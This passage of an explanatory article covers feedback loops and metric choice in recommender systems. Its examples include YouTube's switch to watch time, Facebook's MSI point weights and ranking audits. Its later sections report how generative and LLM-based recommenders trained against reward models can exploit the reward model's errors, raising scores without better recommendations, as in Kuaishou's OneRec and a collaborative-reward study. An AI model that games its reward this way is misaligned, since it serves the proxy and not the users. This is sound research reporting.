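Du and colleagues first compared the methods on logs from Yahoo's front page. This was possible only because Yahoo had chosen each news article at random from a list. They counted only the cases where a method picked the article that Yahoo had shown. Thompson sampling got 30.7% more clicks than a standard model that always picked its top choice, and 10.0% more than a model that sometimes picked at random.

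Alibaba then tested Thompson sampling on live traffic for two weeks in October 2020. Revenue rose by 8.0%, and the total value to advertisers, as measured by their bids, rose by 8.2%. Alibaba had also changed the click model, so some of the gain may not have come from exploration. On the Yahoo logs, the new model beat the standard one even when it ignored uncertainty.

### Correcting the logs

*Propensity weighting* corrects the data after the fact, by giving more weight to observations that were unlikely. If the system showed an item with probability p, its result counts 1 ÷ p times:

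average error over all pairs ≈ (1 ÷ N) × sum over shown pairs of (error ÷ p)

A pair is one user and one item, and N counts all pairs, including those the system didn't show.

Suppose a video site wants to know how many of 2,000 people would like a cooking video. Half are keen cooks, 20% of whom would like it, and half are other people, 2% of whom would. The site shows the video to 90% of the cooks and 10% of the others, so its log has 1,000 views and 182 likes, or 18.2%. Weighting divides each group's likes by the share of that group shown the video, which gives the correct figure of 180 ÷ 0.9 + 2 ÷ 0.1 = 220 likes among 2,000 people, or 11%.

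Small probabilities make the estimate unstable. At p = 0.001, one accidental like counts as a thousand likes. If p is zero, there is no feedback to weight. A ranker that always shows the ten highest-scoring items gives every other item a probability of zero, so the system has to choose partly at random before weighting can help.

Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) relax this requirement in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*. They note that the loop passes only through the model's estimate of each user's preferences, so it is enough to weight each observation by its probability given the estimate at the time, which the platform can record.

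Many systems never recommend the same item to a user twice, so p falls to zero after the first recommendation. The researchers' method, CAFL (causal adjustment for feedback loops), fills such gaps with what the user did in rounds when the recommendation was possible. It assumes that people's responses stay the same over time and that one recommendation doesn't affect the response to another in the same round. Every user-item pair must have had some chance of appearing in at least one round, so CAFL can't fill the gap for an item that the system would never have shown the user.

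Krauth and colleagues tested CAFL only in simulation. In a benchmark with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, it reduced the squared prediction error by 9% compared with no correction, while the best earlier method reduced it by 5%. Training on randomly chosen items still gave better results than CAFL in most cases.

In one simulated setting, CAFL made different users' recommendations less alike, as intended. In another, where the feedback loop had been keeping recommendations varied, both CAFL and training on random data made them more alike.

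Moore and colleagues tried to do without exploration. They trained one network to predict clicks and a second to predict the ad's position from the first network's internal representation. Training penalized the first network whenever the second predicted well, so the representation came to contain little information about position. They then added position to the click prediction separately. They report more accurate estimates on unbiased test data, both simulated and from a major search engine's auctions. But removing position from the representation can't show how people would respond to an ad that never appeared.

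### When a loop runs away

Feedback runs away if Google's β is 1 or more, meaning the prediction grows without limit. If β is 0.2, a lasting outside push of 1 adds 0.2 in the next round, then 0.04, and so on, and the total settles at 1.25. The two recipes' scores were wrong but settled at stable values, so they didn't run away in this sense.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) studied loops in which recommendations also change what users like, in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. They call a loop degenerate if a user's interests move arbitrarily far from where they began. Under mild assumptions, this happens unless the pool of available items grows at least in proportion to time. Exploration can slow or speed up this process. Better training data doesn't solve the problem, because the data may already describe the user's new interests correctly.

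*Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems* (Khritankov and Pilkevich, 2021) models users whose interest in an item rises by a small random amount when they click on it and falls when they pass. Khritankov and Pilkevich proved that random noise in people's interests doesn't stop the feedback loop if the system keeps recommending the same items. In their simulations, interests drifted even when the system picked items at random, but more slowly.

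Occasional loss of interest does limit the loop. If interest in an item returns to its starting distribution with probability q at each step, the expected interest stays below

average step × (1 ÷ q − 1)

The average step in their simulation was 0.005 in log-odds. If resets happen about every 100 steps, the limit is about 0.5, or a 62% chance of a click. If they happen about every 1,000 steps, the limit is about 5, or a 99% chance. Nobody can say which figure is more realistic until someone estimates q from real users.

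### When the loop helps

A feedback loop can also improve a good model. *TransAct* (Xia, Badani and colleagues, 2023) describes a model for Pinterest's main feed that reads a user's last 100 actions and adjusts the ranking immediately. In an A/B test with 1.5% of users in each group, the model raised saves by 11.0% and reduced hidden pins by 10.0%. The improvement was larger when Pinterest launched the model for everyone.

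Xia and colleagues attribute this to a beneficial loop. A more responsive feed led people to click and save more, which gave the model better information about them, and regular retraining added to the gain. They don't say how much larger the improvement was or how they measured it. After a full launch there is no ordinary control group, so other changes at the time could have contributed.

The same model tended to narrow the feed, and people in the test saw 2–3% fewer broad topics. Pinterest reduced the drop to about 1% by hiding a random stretch of each user's most recent actions during training. Without retraining, much of the gain in saves faded within two weeks, so Pinterest retrains the model twice a week. The company still shuffles the order of pins in a very small share of sessions so that it can compare new versions fairly before a live test.

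More recent work suggests that the gap between test and launch is not unique to Pinterest. In *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, Zheng and Zhao (2025), who work at the games platform Roblox, report evidence from real experiments that A/B tests often favour the current model. They argue that the current model has shaped most of the data, while a new one with a small share of traffic has had little data from its own choices to learn from. A company can therefore reject a better model or underestimate its benefit. This is the opposite of the error in the "KEEP ratchet" at NetEase, where changes survived by luck.

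Tests can also give wrong results when both models train on the same data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) calls this "symbiosis bias". If the new model shows recently published posts more often, it collects data on them, and the old model learns from that data too. The control group then gets some of the benefit, and the test understates the difference between the models.

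Alibaba avoided this by labelling each observation with the model that produced it and training each model only on its own observations. This makes the comparison cleaner but gives each model less data. If each test group has 1.5% of users, neither model performs as it would with everyone's data, and a model that needs a lot of data could lose the test even though it would perform better after a full launch.

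## YouTube and Facebook: changing what the feed is rewarded for

Cleaner training data helps a recommender predict what people will do, but someone still has to decide which actions count. In 2012 YouTube stopped ranking videos mainly by clicks and started ranking them by watch time. In 2018 Facebook began to award points for "meaningful social interactions". Each change fixed part of an old problem, and the people making videos and posts soon adjusted to the new metric.

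### From clicks to minutes at YouTube

When Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, his team's main metric was video views, and machine learning was very good at increasing them. Goodrow told Businessworld that the system, like a rocket booster, speeds a product up in whatever direction it is pointing.

Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* gives his example of the wrong direction. Someone searches for footage of a recent fight, and YouTube recommends a video with a punch in the thumbnail and a knockout in the title. The video just shows a man in his living room talking about the fight. The viewer leaves and tries another, so each disappointing video adds a view, much as bad results added queries at Bing.

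Some creators built their channels on this flaw. The "Reply Girls" posted responses to popular videos, with thumbnails that showed their cleavage, so that YouTube would suggest them beside the originals. In an interview with WNYC Studios, Goodrow compared ranking by clicks to a camera shop that recommends whatever most people buy. He said ranking by watch time was like hearing from customers afterwards how much they liked the camera. That comparison overstates what watch time measures, which is how long people watched a video rather than how much they liked it.

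YouTube made the switch on 15 March 2012, and daily views fell by about 20% in one day. With a fifth fewer views, total watch time grows only if the average view becomes more than 25% longer (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). Goodrow said it was soon clear from the logs that YouTube had as many visitors as before and that watch time had risen significantly. Later that year, YouTube reported that people were clicking less and watching more.

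YouTube gave no figure for the first weeks, but it later told Business Insider that watch time had kept growing by 50% a year. Digiday reported that watch time in the second quarter of 2015 was 60% higher than a year earlier, and a YouTube executive credited the new metric. Smartphones were spreading in the same years, so we can't tell from the growth figures how much the metric contributed.

Creators who had depended on misleading thumbnails lost income because of the change. One told Goodrow that he had quit his job to make videos and could no longer pay his mortgage. YouTube had less to lose, because it can show more ads to people who watch longer.

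Within months, creators were trying to exploit watch time. Some shortened their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, and others lengthened them to collect more minutes. YouTube warned that neither tactic would necessarily work, because it ranked a video by its contribution to the whole viewing session. For example, if everyone finishes a four-minute video but the average viewer leaves a padded twelve-minute version after six minutes, the padded version gets more minutes per view. But if people then watch ten more minutes after the short video and only five after the padded one, the short video contributes more to the session, 14 minutes compared with 11. A session metric can still reward creators for saving a video's ending for part two.

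By 2019 critics were calling YouTube addictive and blaming it for spreading extreme material. Fortune (2019) reported that the company was working on "quality watch time" but had not decided how to measure it. YouTube also asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and trains a model to predict how everyone else would rate them.

Surveys can also mislead if satisfied viewers are more likely to answer them. Suppose 600 of a video's 1,000 viewers are glad they watched it and 400 regret it. If 10% of the first group answer the survey but only 2% of the second do, because most of them left early, 60 of the 68 answers are favourable. A model trained on these answers would estimate that 88% of viewers are satisfied, when the true figure is 60%. Star ratings also don't measure accuracy, since a viewer may give five stars to a confident video about a useless cure before trying it.

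### Thirty points for a comment

Facebook's likes, comments and reshares declined through 2017, and people were writing fewer posts about their own lives. Staff never fully worked out why, but suspected that professional video was part of the problem. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour interaction between friends and family. He said the change was meant to improve users' well-being and that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. In internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), staff also gave the decline in engagement as a reason for the change.

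In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz reports the point scale for Facebook's new metric, meaningful social interactions (MSI). A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a reply to an event invitation 15. A "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30, and a comment needed about five different words to qualify. Facebook multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people were connected only through a group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

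Staff put the first version together in little more than a month. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also predicted how many more posts people would write if they received extra likes or comments, based on experiments that gave some posts this extra feedback. The weights therefore partly reflected what encourages people to post. Jenna Burrell, of the research group Data & Society, pointed out that the document describing this work doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

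Respondents had said that whom they interacted with mattered more than how. But the weights for different actions varied by a factor of 30, while a stranger's action still earned 30% of its full points. A stranger's long comment was worth 9 points, the same as nine likes from friends if a friend's action counted in full.

The News Feed used predictions of these actions to order posts. In the following example, the probabilities are invented, but the points are from the 2018 scale. A user might see either a post about gardening or a post that attacks a politician.

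| Predicted action | Points | Gardening post: chance | Gardening post: score | Political post: chance | Political post: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 0.20 | 3% | 0.03 |
| Angry reaction | 5 | 0% | 0 | 4% | 0.20 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 1% | 0.05 | 2% | 0.10 |
| Long comment | 30 | 0.5% | 0.15 | 2% | 0.60 |
| Total | | | 0.40 | | 0.93 |

The political post scores more than twice as high, although the user is almost seven times as likely to like the gardening post. Most of the difference comes from comments. If the angry reaction were worth nothing, the political post would still score higher, by 0.73 to 0.40, and the order would change only if a long comment counted for less than 8 points.

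Another term, "downstream MSI", raised a post's score if the system predicted comments or shares further along a chain of reshares. Suppose each showing of the political post leads to 0.05 long comments further down the chain, and each showing of the gardening post leads to 0.005. If those comments also count 30 points, the scores become 2.43 and 0.55. Most of the political post's score then comes from arguments among people this user may never meet.

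### Writing for the formula

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking favoured divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying", which got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them attacks on BuzzFeed or arguments about race. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year, so he had a reason to want the formula changed.

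Facebook's researchers found evidence that supported him. In a November 2018 analysis of links to BuzzFeed, posts with more negative comments got more clicks, and the pattern held for 13 other popular publishers and domains. This was only a correlation, since bad news attracts both clicks and unhappy comments, but publishers who see the same pattern in their own figures will still respond to it.

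Political parties described the same pressure. One party's social media team in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Facebook's researchers reported in April 2019 that parties in Spain "have learnt that harsh attacks on their opponents net the highest engagement". But parties may prefer to blame Facebook for their own tone. According to outside figures, insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence, which could also explain the rise.

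Facebook had tested three strengths of the formula on some of its users before the launch, a spokeswoman told Metz. An ordinary A/B test can't detect how publishers will adapt to a new formula. If 1% of users get a new ranking, a publisher's traffic hardly changes, so the publisher has no reason to write differently. Once everyone gets the new ranking, publishers can gain traffic by writing angrier posts, and the system then ranks a different pool of posts from the one in the test.

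Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* that a Facebook comment consisting of a single full stop once counted for as much as 15 likes, and people posted such comments to push a post up the feed. Facebook also wanted people to use live video, so its weight could reach 600, which helped several low-quality videos spread very fast.

Tests from August 2018 showed that Facebook's change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. But when the company's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that summer, they found that many thought their feeds had got worse.

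Facebook rejected the broader accusation. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", some of which had been growing for decades. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) wrote that journalists had quoted selectively from leaked material and that some proposed fixes would do more harm than good. Both points are reasonable, but neither explains why the formula gave a comment 30 points whether its author was grateful or furious.

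### What the corrections cost

On 31 January 2018, Facebook (2018) announced that changes such as showing fewer viral videos had cut time on the service by roughly 50 million hours a day. The BBC's *Facebook users spending less time online* put this at about 5%, which implies a total of around a billion hours a day. This is Zuckerberg's best-known figure for how much a healthier feed reduced use, but it predates the new formula, since the fall came in the last three months of 2017. Facebook's results for that quarter still beat expectations.

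Sources disagree about how MSI itself affected time spent. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Facebook had predicted. Metz cites an internal note from November 2019 according to which daily users, revenue and time looking at the News Feed all rose during 2018. Time on the feed and time on the whole platform could have moved in opposite directions, but the published documents don't show whether they did. By early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that maximising MSI no longer increased the number of sessions.

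Facebook's changes to the angry reaction give the clearest evidence on whether reweighting a feed reduces user activity. Facebook cut the weight of every emoji reaction from five likes to four in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it set anger to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Facebook's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and that their activity didn't change. The company had debated lowering the weight since 2019 and apparently could have done so without reducing activity. Facebook adjusted other signals in the same period, including single-character comments, so the change to anger may not explain all of the improvement.

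Reason (2021) objected that coverage of the angry emoji left out "love", which had the same weight and was used about 25 times as often. A 2020 document gave weekly totals of 63 billion likes, 11 billion loves and 429 million angry reactions. At five points for each reaction, anger would have supplied under 2% of the points from these three buttons. Reason was right that the formula didn't single out anger. But sitewide totals don't determine how posts rank against each other. Angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic political posts, so they raised those posts relative to others.

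Removing the downstream term was harder. Early tests showed that reducing it for civic and health posts limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change to other topics. After briefing Zuckerberg, she wrote that he was open to testing the idea but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In effect, staff could correct the metric only if doing so didn't materially lower it. Facebook has not published how much the civic and health change reduced engagement, or how much a broader one would have.

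A correction limited to certain topics also depends on software that recognises them. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal plan for countries at risk of violence, notes that its civic classifier missed a lot of content in many of those countries. The experiment would remove the downstream share term from all posts for 1% of users and compare them with another 1% over a month. Two more groups would test limits on how fast and how far a post could spread through reshares. Researchers would track inflammatory content, misinformation, sessions and MSI.

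Facebook also reduced the scores of posts it thought were harmful, often by half. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as much as a billion, and a post with a score that high would still be at the top of the feed after its score was halved.

### Asking Twitter users what they wanted

Outside researchers can't read a company's internal surveys unless they leak, but they can run their own. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of Twitter's ranking with 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023. Participants used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts.

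A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking had chosen for each participant and covered the page so the participant couldn't see them yet. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated both sets in one randomly ordered list, so each person served as their own control and rated tweets from both feeds on the same day.

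The researchers give the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings varied in the newest-first feed.

| Outcome | Twitter's ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed in the tweet | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed in the tweet | +0.22 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
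| Reader's view of those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |

If anger ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would make the average tweet in Twitter's selection angrier than about 68% of the newest-first tweets. The pattern was similar when the language model GPT-4 rated the same tweets, so the result doesn't depend only on readers' own politics.

Participants did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter had chosen for them, although Milli and colleagues had expected them to. Readers of Twitter's selection reported more of all four emotions the researchers measured, including happiness and anger. The researchers had expected the selection to leave people happier but less angry, because companies use A/B tests to find rankings that bring people back.

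The researchers then built a third feed from the collected tweets that each person said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility. It may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with, so asking users what they want doesn't guarantee a balanced feed. A real platform would also have to predict users' answers, since it can't ask about every tweet.

The audit measured reactions to about twenty tweets at a time. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a longer, randomised test on Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. Researchers assigned 2,000 politically affiliated American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed maximised predicted engagement, another showed the newest posts first, and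 the third reduced the reach of toxic posts and of users who posted very often.

Compared with the newest-first feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. After the election, people with the less toxic feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. The engagement feed made no statistically significant difference to how much people posted, liked or shared, though a commercial ranker with far more data would probably increase that activity more. Bluesky's users lean left, so the results may not apply to other networks.

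### Do people want what they click on?

Economists distinguish *revealed preference*, what people choose, from *stated preference*, what they say they want. Defenders of engagement ranking argue that choices are better evidence, because people can say they want something without giving anything up for it. Someone who tells a survey that they want documentaries but watches comedies every evening is giving up their time for comedies. Survey respondents may also give the answer that makes them look good.

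Defenders of ranked feeds can point to usage as evidence that the feeds serve people well. Milli and colleagues mention Twitter's own randomised experiments, in which people spent more time with the ranked feed than with the newest-first one. *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, quotes a 2018 presentation in which a Facebook employee wrote that "usage and engagement immediately drops" when the company turns ranking off.

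But different measures of behaviour can conflict. At YouTube, clicks favoured the video of the man in his living room and watch time counted against it, so the company had to decide which measure to trust. Following an account is also behaviour, and it is more deliberate than pausing over a tweet. Critics of engagement ranking suspect that it learns mostly from quick, habitual reactions, which people might not endorse if they thought about them.

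The system can also treat an action as the opposite of what the user meant. Zuckerberg once encouraged a user to express dislike with the angry reaction, but at the time, using it made Facebook show more posts of the same kind.

Defenders have a good answer to the point about following, which is that someone may follow a friend and want to see only the friend's most heated posts, but have no button for saying so. The ranking would then select the posts the user would have picked by hand. This is why Milli and colleagues asked about individual tweets. Their results count against this defence for political tweets, but it is harder to dismiss for Twitter's selection as a whole.

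Users' choices within a feed also can't reveal what they think of its effects on everyone else. The Facebook employee who praised ranking in 2018 also argued that it left "bad" friendships with almost no downside, because users would rarely see posts from people they had little in common with. By this account, people accepted more such friends and then had less reason to share anything personal with an audience of near-strangers. Each user may prefer the ranked feed on any given day and still miss the posts that their friends no longer write. Colleagues disagreed with this account in the comments, and it would be difficult to test without changing whole networks of friends at once.

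Surveys and behaviour are both proxies, so a platform can use each to check the other. Milli and colleagues cite an earlier method that counts passive engagement only to the extent that it predicts what users say they want. Facebook moved partly towards this approach. Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, said it was using "more and more survey evidence" about what people find meaningful, according to Platformer's *Nick Clegg tries to reset the conversation*.

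### Pinterest rewards what happens next

Other platforms look for better evidence in later behaviour. The most obvious candidate is *retention*, whether people come back. It is hard to train on because it can't be measured until days later, and nobody knows which of hundreds of recommendations brought a person back. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest searched for earlier signs of retention.

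Among people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, about 4% became regular users, active on at least three days in each of the following two weeks. A model predicted who would become a regular user from people's actions on the day between these two-week periods. Given one person who became a regular user and one who didn't, it ranked them correctly 65–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

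Raw counts were misleading. Suppose someone usually sees 100 pins and clicks on four, but today scrolls through 400 and clicks on eight. Clicks have doubled, but the click rate has halved from 4% to 2%. When the Pinterest team compared each person's rate with that person's recent norm, clicks went from a good sign to a bad one. Saving pins and exploring related ones remained good signs on both measures.

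Pinterest then gave its ranking models credit for what people did after opening a recommended pin:

reward = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the value of the next action, r₂ is the value of the action after that, and so on. The discount γ, at most 1, reduces the credit for actions further from the recommendation. If γ is 0.8, each save is worth 1, and the user saves pins at the second and fifth steps, the original pin's credit is 0.8 + 0.41 = 1.21. Saves, downloads and screenshots count toward this credit, but opening more pins does not.

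A second, negative reward penalised pins that people opened and closed within a second without doing anything useful afterwards. In the first live test, the home feed's overall metrics improved, but longer measurement showed that less active users were returning less often. The home feed was also drawing activity away from other parts of Pinterest. The team found that a single time limit didn't suit everyone, and shortened it to half a second for less active users. In a month-long test of this change, the trend in returning users was positive for both less active and more active users.

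A third reward doubled the training weight of pins that a user engaged with and that were unlike their known interests. Each home feed test covered 1.5% of traffic for about a month.

| Reward added to the home feed | Successful sessions, core users | Successful sessions, other users | Time spent, core users | Time spent, other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later saves, downloads and screenshots | +0.24% | +0.48% | +0.09% | +0.10% |
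| Penalty for pins closed at once | +0.16% | +0.16% | +0.46% | +0.24% |
| New interests | +0.10% | +0.10% | +0.16% | +0.11% |

These gains came without a visible drop in immediate engagement, because Pinterest chose the ranking weights to keep it about level. The number of people using Pinterest each week rose by about 0.1% with the first reward.

However, the definition of a successful session is broad. A session needs only one action from a list that includes searching and opening a pin, so it still counts if someone searches for a lamp, finds nothing and leaves. The link between deep sessions and retention is also a correlation. People who already love Pinterest save more pins and come back sooner, but persuading someone else to save a pin may not make them return.

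Creators could exploit each reward. A recipe with no working link gives people little choice but to screenshot it. A guide cut into six pins can collect six saves. Text too small to read in the feed could keep people on a pin for more than a second, avoiding the penalty. Rewarding new interests is probably safer, because a strange pin earns nothing unless the user responds to it. But a response out of curiosity about something shocking would also count.

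### Netflix weights its training examples

Netflix depends on subscriptions, so it has a stronger reason than most platforms to care whether people stay. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender built on a language model, which takes a member's viewing history as text input and scores the whole catalogue. Separate reward models estimate how strongly each kind of engagement correlates with good long-term outcomes. An action gets more weight if members who take it tend to return to Netflix, explore more of the catalogue or watch steadily over time.

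The weight enters the training loss directly:

loss = −weight × log(predicted probability of the title the member chose)

Suppose members with similar histories choose a thriller 75% of the time and a documentary 25% of the time. An unweighted model learns those probabilities and ranks the thriller first. If the reward models give the documentary three times the thriller's weight, the model learns to score the two titles equally, because 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3.

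Netflix tested the new system on about 10% of its traffic for four weeks. The company's core metric, which Li and colleagues don't name, rose by a statistically significant 0.006%. The new model's final training also used only about a fortieth as many labelled examples as the competing system's. But the test compared two entire recommenders, so we can't tell how much the reward weights contributed. Four weeks is also only about one billing cycle for Netflix subscribers, which is a short time for measuring long-term satisfaction.

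The weights could be wrong in the same way as eBay's estimates of its advertising. If loyal members like documentaries, documentaries will seem to create loyalty, and Netflix will recommend them to people who would prefer a thriller. Some weights also serve the business more directly, by balancing films against games, live events and podcasts. A member who stays for the films may be shown more games because Netflix wants to promote its games.

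Studios could also design shows to score well on the long-term rewards. A series that ends every episode on a cliffhanger brings people back whether or not they are glad they started it. Retention counts satisfied members the same as those who stay to find out how a mystery ends or who have forgotten to cancel.

Weighting limits the damage in one respect, because the model still learns only from titles that members chose. In early experiments, Li and colleagues got further gains from reinforcement learning, which lets a model search more freely for high rewards, but they postponed using it, mainly because of the cost of training.

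## Recommenders and ad writers trained on predicted feedback

Netflix's recommender learns only from titles that members chose. At other companies, a model proposes items or writes ads, and developers score each proposal and train the model to produce more of what scores well. Users have never seen most of these proposals, so developers have no clicks or viewing times to score them with. They instead use a reward model, which predicts from past behaviour how users would have responded.

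### Scoring items that nobody has seen

A *generative recommender* replaces the separate search and ranking stages with one model that generates the code of the next item to show. In *MiniOneRec* (Kong, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), an open-source system of this kind, each product has a code of three numbers from 0 to 255. Given the codes of the products in a person's history, the model generates the next code one number at a time, much as a language model generates words.

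It first learns by imitation, predicting the product that each person chose next. Imitation can't teach it that some other product would have been better. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates a group of candidates for the same person, typically 16, and something has to score them all. The update depends on how each candidate compares with the rest:

advantage = (candidate's score − average score in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

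Training makes candidates with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the recommender proposes four videos, each of which would hold a viewer for 30 seconds. The reward model predicts 30 seconds for three of them and 50 for the fourth, which is unlike anything in the reward model's training data. The advantages are −0.58 for each of the three and +1.73 for the fourth, so the recommender can learn only the reward model's mistake from this group. An overestimate in an ad auction wins one slot, but here it also leads the recommender to propose more videos like the overrated one.

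*OxygenREC-v2* (2026) describes this as a recurring problem in industrial systems. A ranking model trained on stored data gives unreliable scores to unfamiliar outputs, so the recommender can raise its score without making better recommendations. The stored data also reflect what earlier rankers showed, as at Pinterest.

In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, Xu, Yao and Zou (2026) studied rewards from production rankers like those used by their employer, the Chinese retailer JD.com. The reward helped most when the recommender was unsure and the ranker could tell the person's actual choice from the other candidates. In other cases it made little difference or did harm, so their method applies the reward selectively. The method tests the ranker against a choice already in the log, so it can't establish how well the ranker scores products nobody has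 seen.

### Kuaishou compares predicted and real feedback

The Chinese short-video company Kuaishou has 400 million daily users across its main app and Kuaishou Lite. The first version of its generative recommender, OneRec, used only a reward model for reinforcement learning. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) criticizes that design because computing limits meant Kuaishou could generate and score candidates for only 1% of users, and because the recommender could learn to exploit biases in the reward model. The report describes the earlier reward model as susceptible to reward hacking but doesn't document a case.

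The second version can also learn from what users did with the videos they saw. Raw viewing time would favour long videos, so Kuaishou compares each viewing with the same person's habits. It groups the videos in a user's history by length, with wider groups for longer videos, and calculates

score = share of the user's past videos of similar length that they watched for no longer than this one

If someone watches 50 seconds of a one-minute video, and that is at least as long as they spent on 18 of 20 similar videos, the video scores 0.9. If they then watch two minutes of a ten-minute video, and that is at least as long as they spent on only 5 of 20 similar videos, it scores 0.25, despite the longer viewing time. Within each batch of training data, the top quarter of scores count as +1, videos with explicit negative feedback such as a "dislike" count as −1, and training ignores the rest.

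Kuaishou tested three versions of the new recommender on live traffic. The table gives each one's change from the original OneRec.

| | Reward model | Real user feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the main app | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
| Time in Kuaishou Lite | +0.163% | +0.213% | +0.207% |
| Likes, main app | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Comments, main app | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |

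Real feedback did slightly better on time in the app, which Kuaishou considers its most important metric. Each version did best on what its reward measured. The reward model combines several goals, including likes and comments, while the feedback signal mostly measures viewing time. The result would also fit the theory that the reward model had flaws for the recommender to exploit, but the difference in goals, which is the OneRec team's own explanation, is simpler.

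The reward-model version also increased real comments by 15.5%. Hacking would raise the predicted score without a matching rise in what users did, but the report omits the predicted scores. It also gives no margins of error for gaps of 0.03 and 0.05 percentage points. A better test would train two recommenders on the same videos, one on predicted viewing time and the other on observed viewing time, and compare the viewing time each produces.

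Real feedback removes the reward model's errors, but viewing time is still a proxy, and creators could exploit the grouping by length. If one group runs from 32 to 64 seconds, a 63-second video can collect almost twice as much viewing time as a 33-second one and still be compared with it rather than with longer videos.

The method also needs feedback on the new recommender's own choices. When Kuaishou trained OneRec only on videos picked by its older system, time in the main app rose by 0.165%, but comments fell by 5.0% and views by 0.9%. After the team added data from OneRec's own recommendations, which by then served 25% of traffic, time rose by 0.227%, comments by 6.4% and views by 0.7%.

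New videos have little feedback of any kind. In a separate test, a version of OneRec-V2 trained with real feedback and no reward model handled every request from 1% of Kuaishou's users. Compared with the original OneRec, likes, comments and similar actions rose by 10% to 29% on the main app, but views of "cold-start" videos, those with little viewing history, fell by 44.7% there and by 36.7% on Kuaishou Lite. The OneRec team calls this a critical challenge. Avoiding the reward model's errors didn't stop the recommendations from narrowing.

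### A score that is partly the same for everyone

*What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolated one part of a reward model that a recommender can exploit. The reward came from *collaborative filtering*, which predicts a person's choices from patterns in many people's histories. The study used public Amazon data on beauty products (15,750 test users and 7,819 items) and sports goods (19,679 users and 10,052 items).

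A small language model first learned to imitate users' choices. It then went through 400 steps of reinforcement learning, with a fixed collaborative-filtering model scoring everything it proposed. On the beauty data, the share of users whose actual next item appeared in the language model's top ten barely changed, from 8.51% to 8.43%, but the number of different items it ranked first for at least one user fell from 1,317 to 837.

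The scoring model was not simply recommending the same things to everyone. When Li and colleagues had it rank the whole catalogue itself, it put 3,407 different items first. They therefore split its score into two parts:

r(u, i) = m(i) + ε(u, i)

Here r is the score of item i for user u, m(i) is the item's average score over many users' histories, and ε is how far r is above or below that average. Suppose a shampoo averages 9 and a beard oil averages 4. For a man with a beard, the shampoo scores 9.5 and the beard oil 8. The shampoo has the higher r, but the beard oil has the higher ε, at 4 compared with 0.5.

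The researchers then trained separate recommenders on different parts of the score, which they corrected in two ways. *Centring* subtracts the item's average, estimated from 4,000 histories, and leaves only ε, the deviation from that average. *Standardisation* also divides by how much the item's score varies between users, because otherwise items with widely varying scores keep an advantage through their larger deviations. A lower limit on the divisor prevents huge rewards for items whose scores barely vary.

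| Reward used in training | Beauty: different items ranked first | Beauty: next item in top ten | Sports: different items ranked first | Sports: next item in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after imitation) | 1,317 | 8.51% | 840 | 4.73% |
| Random numbers | 1,313 | 8.49% | 840 | 4.76% |
| Full score | 837 | 8.43% | 169 | 4.18% |
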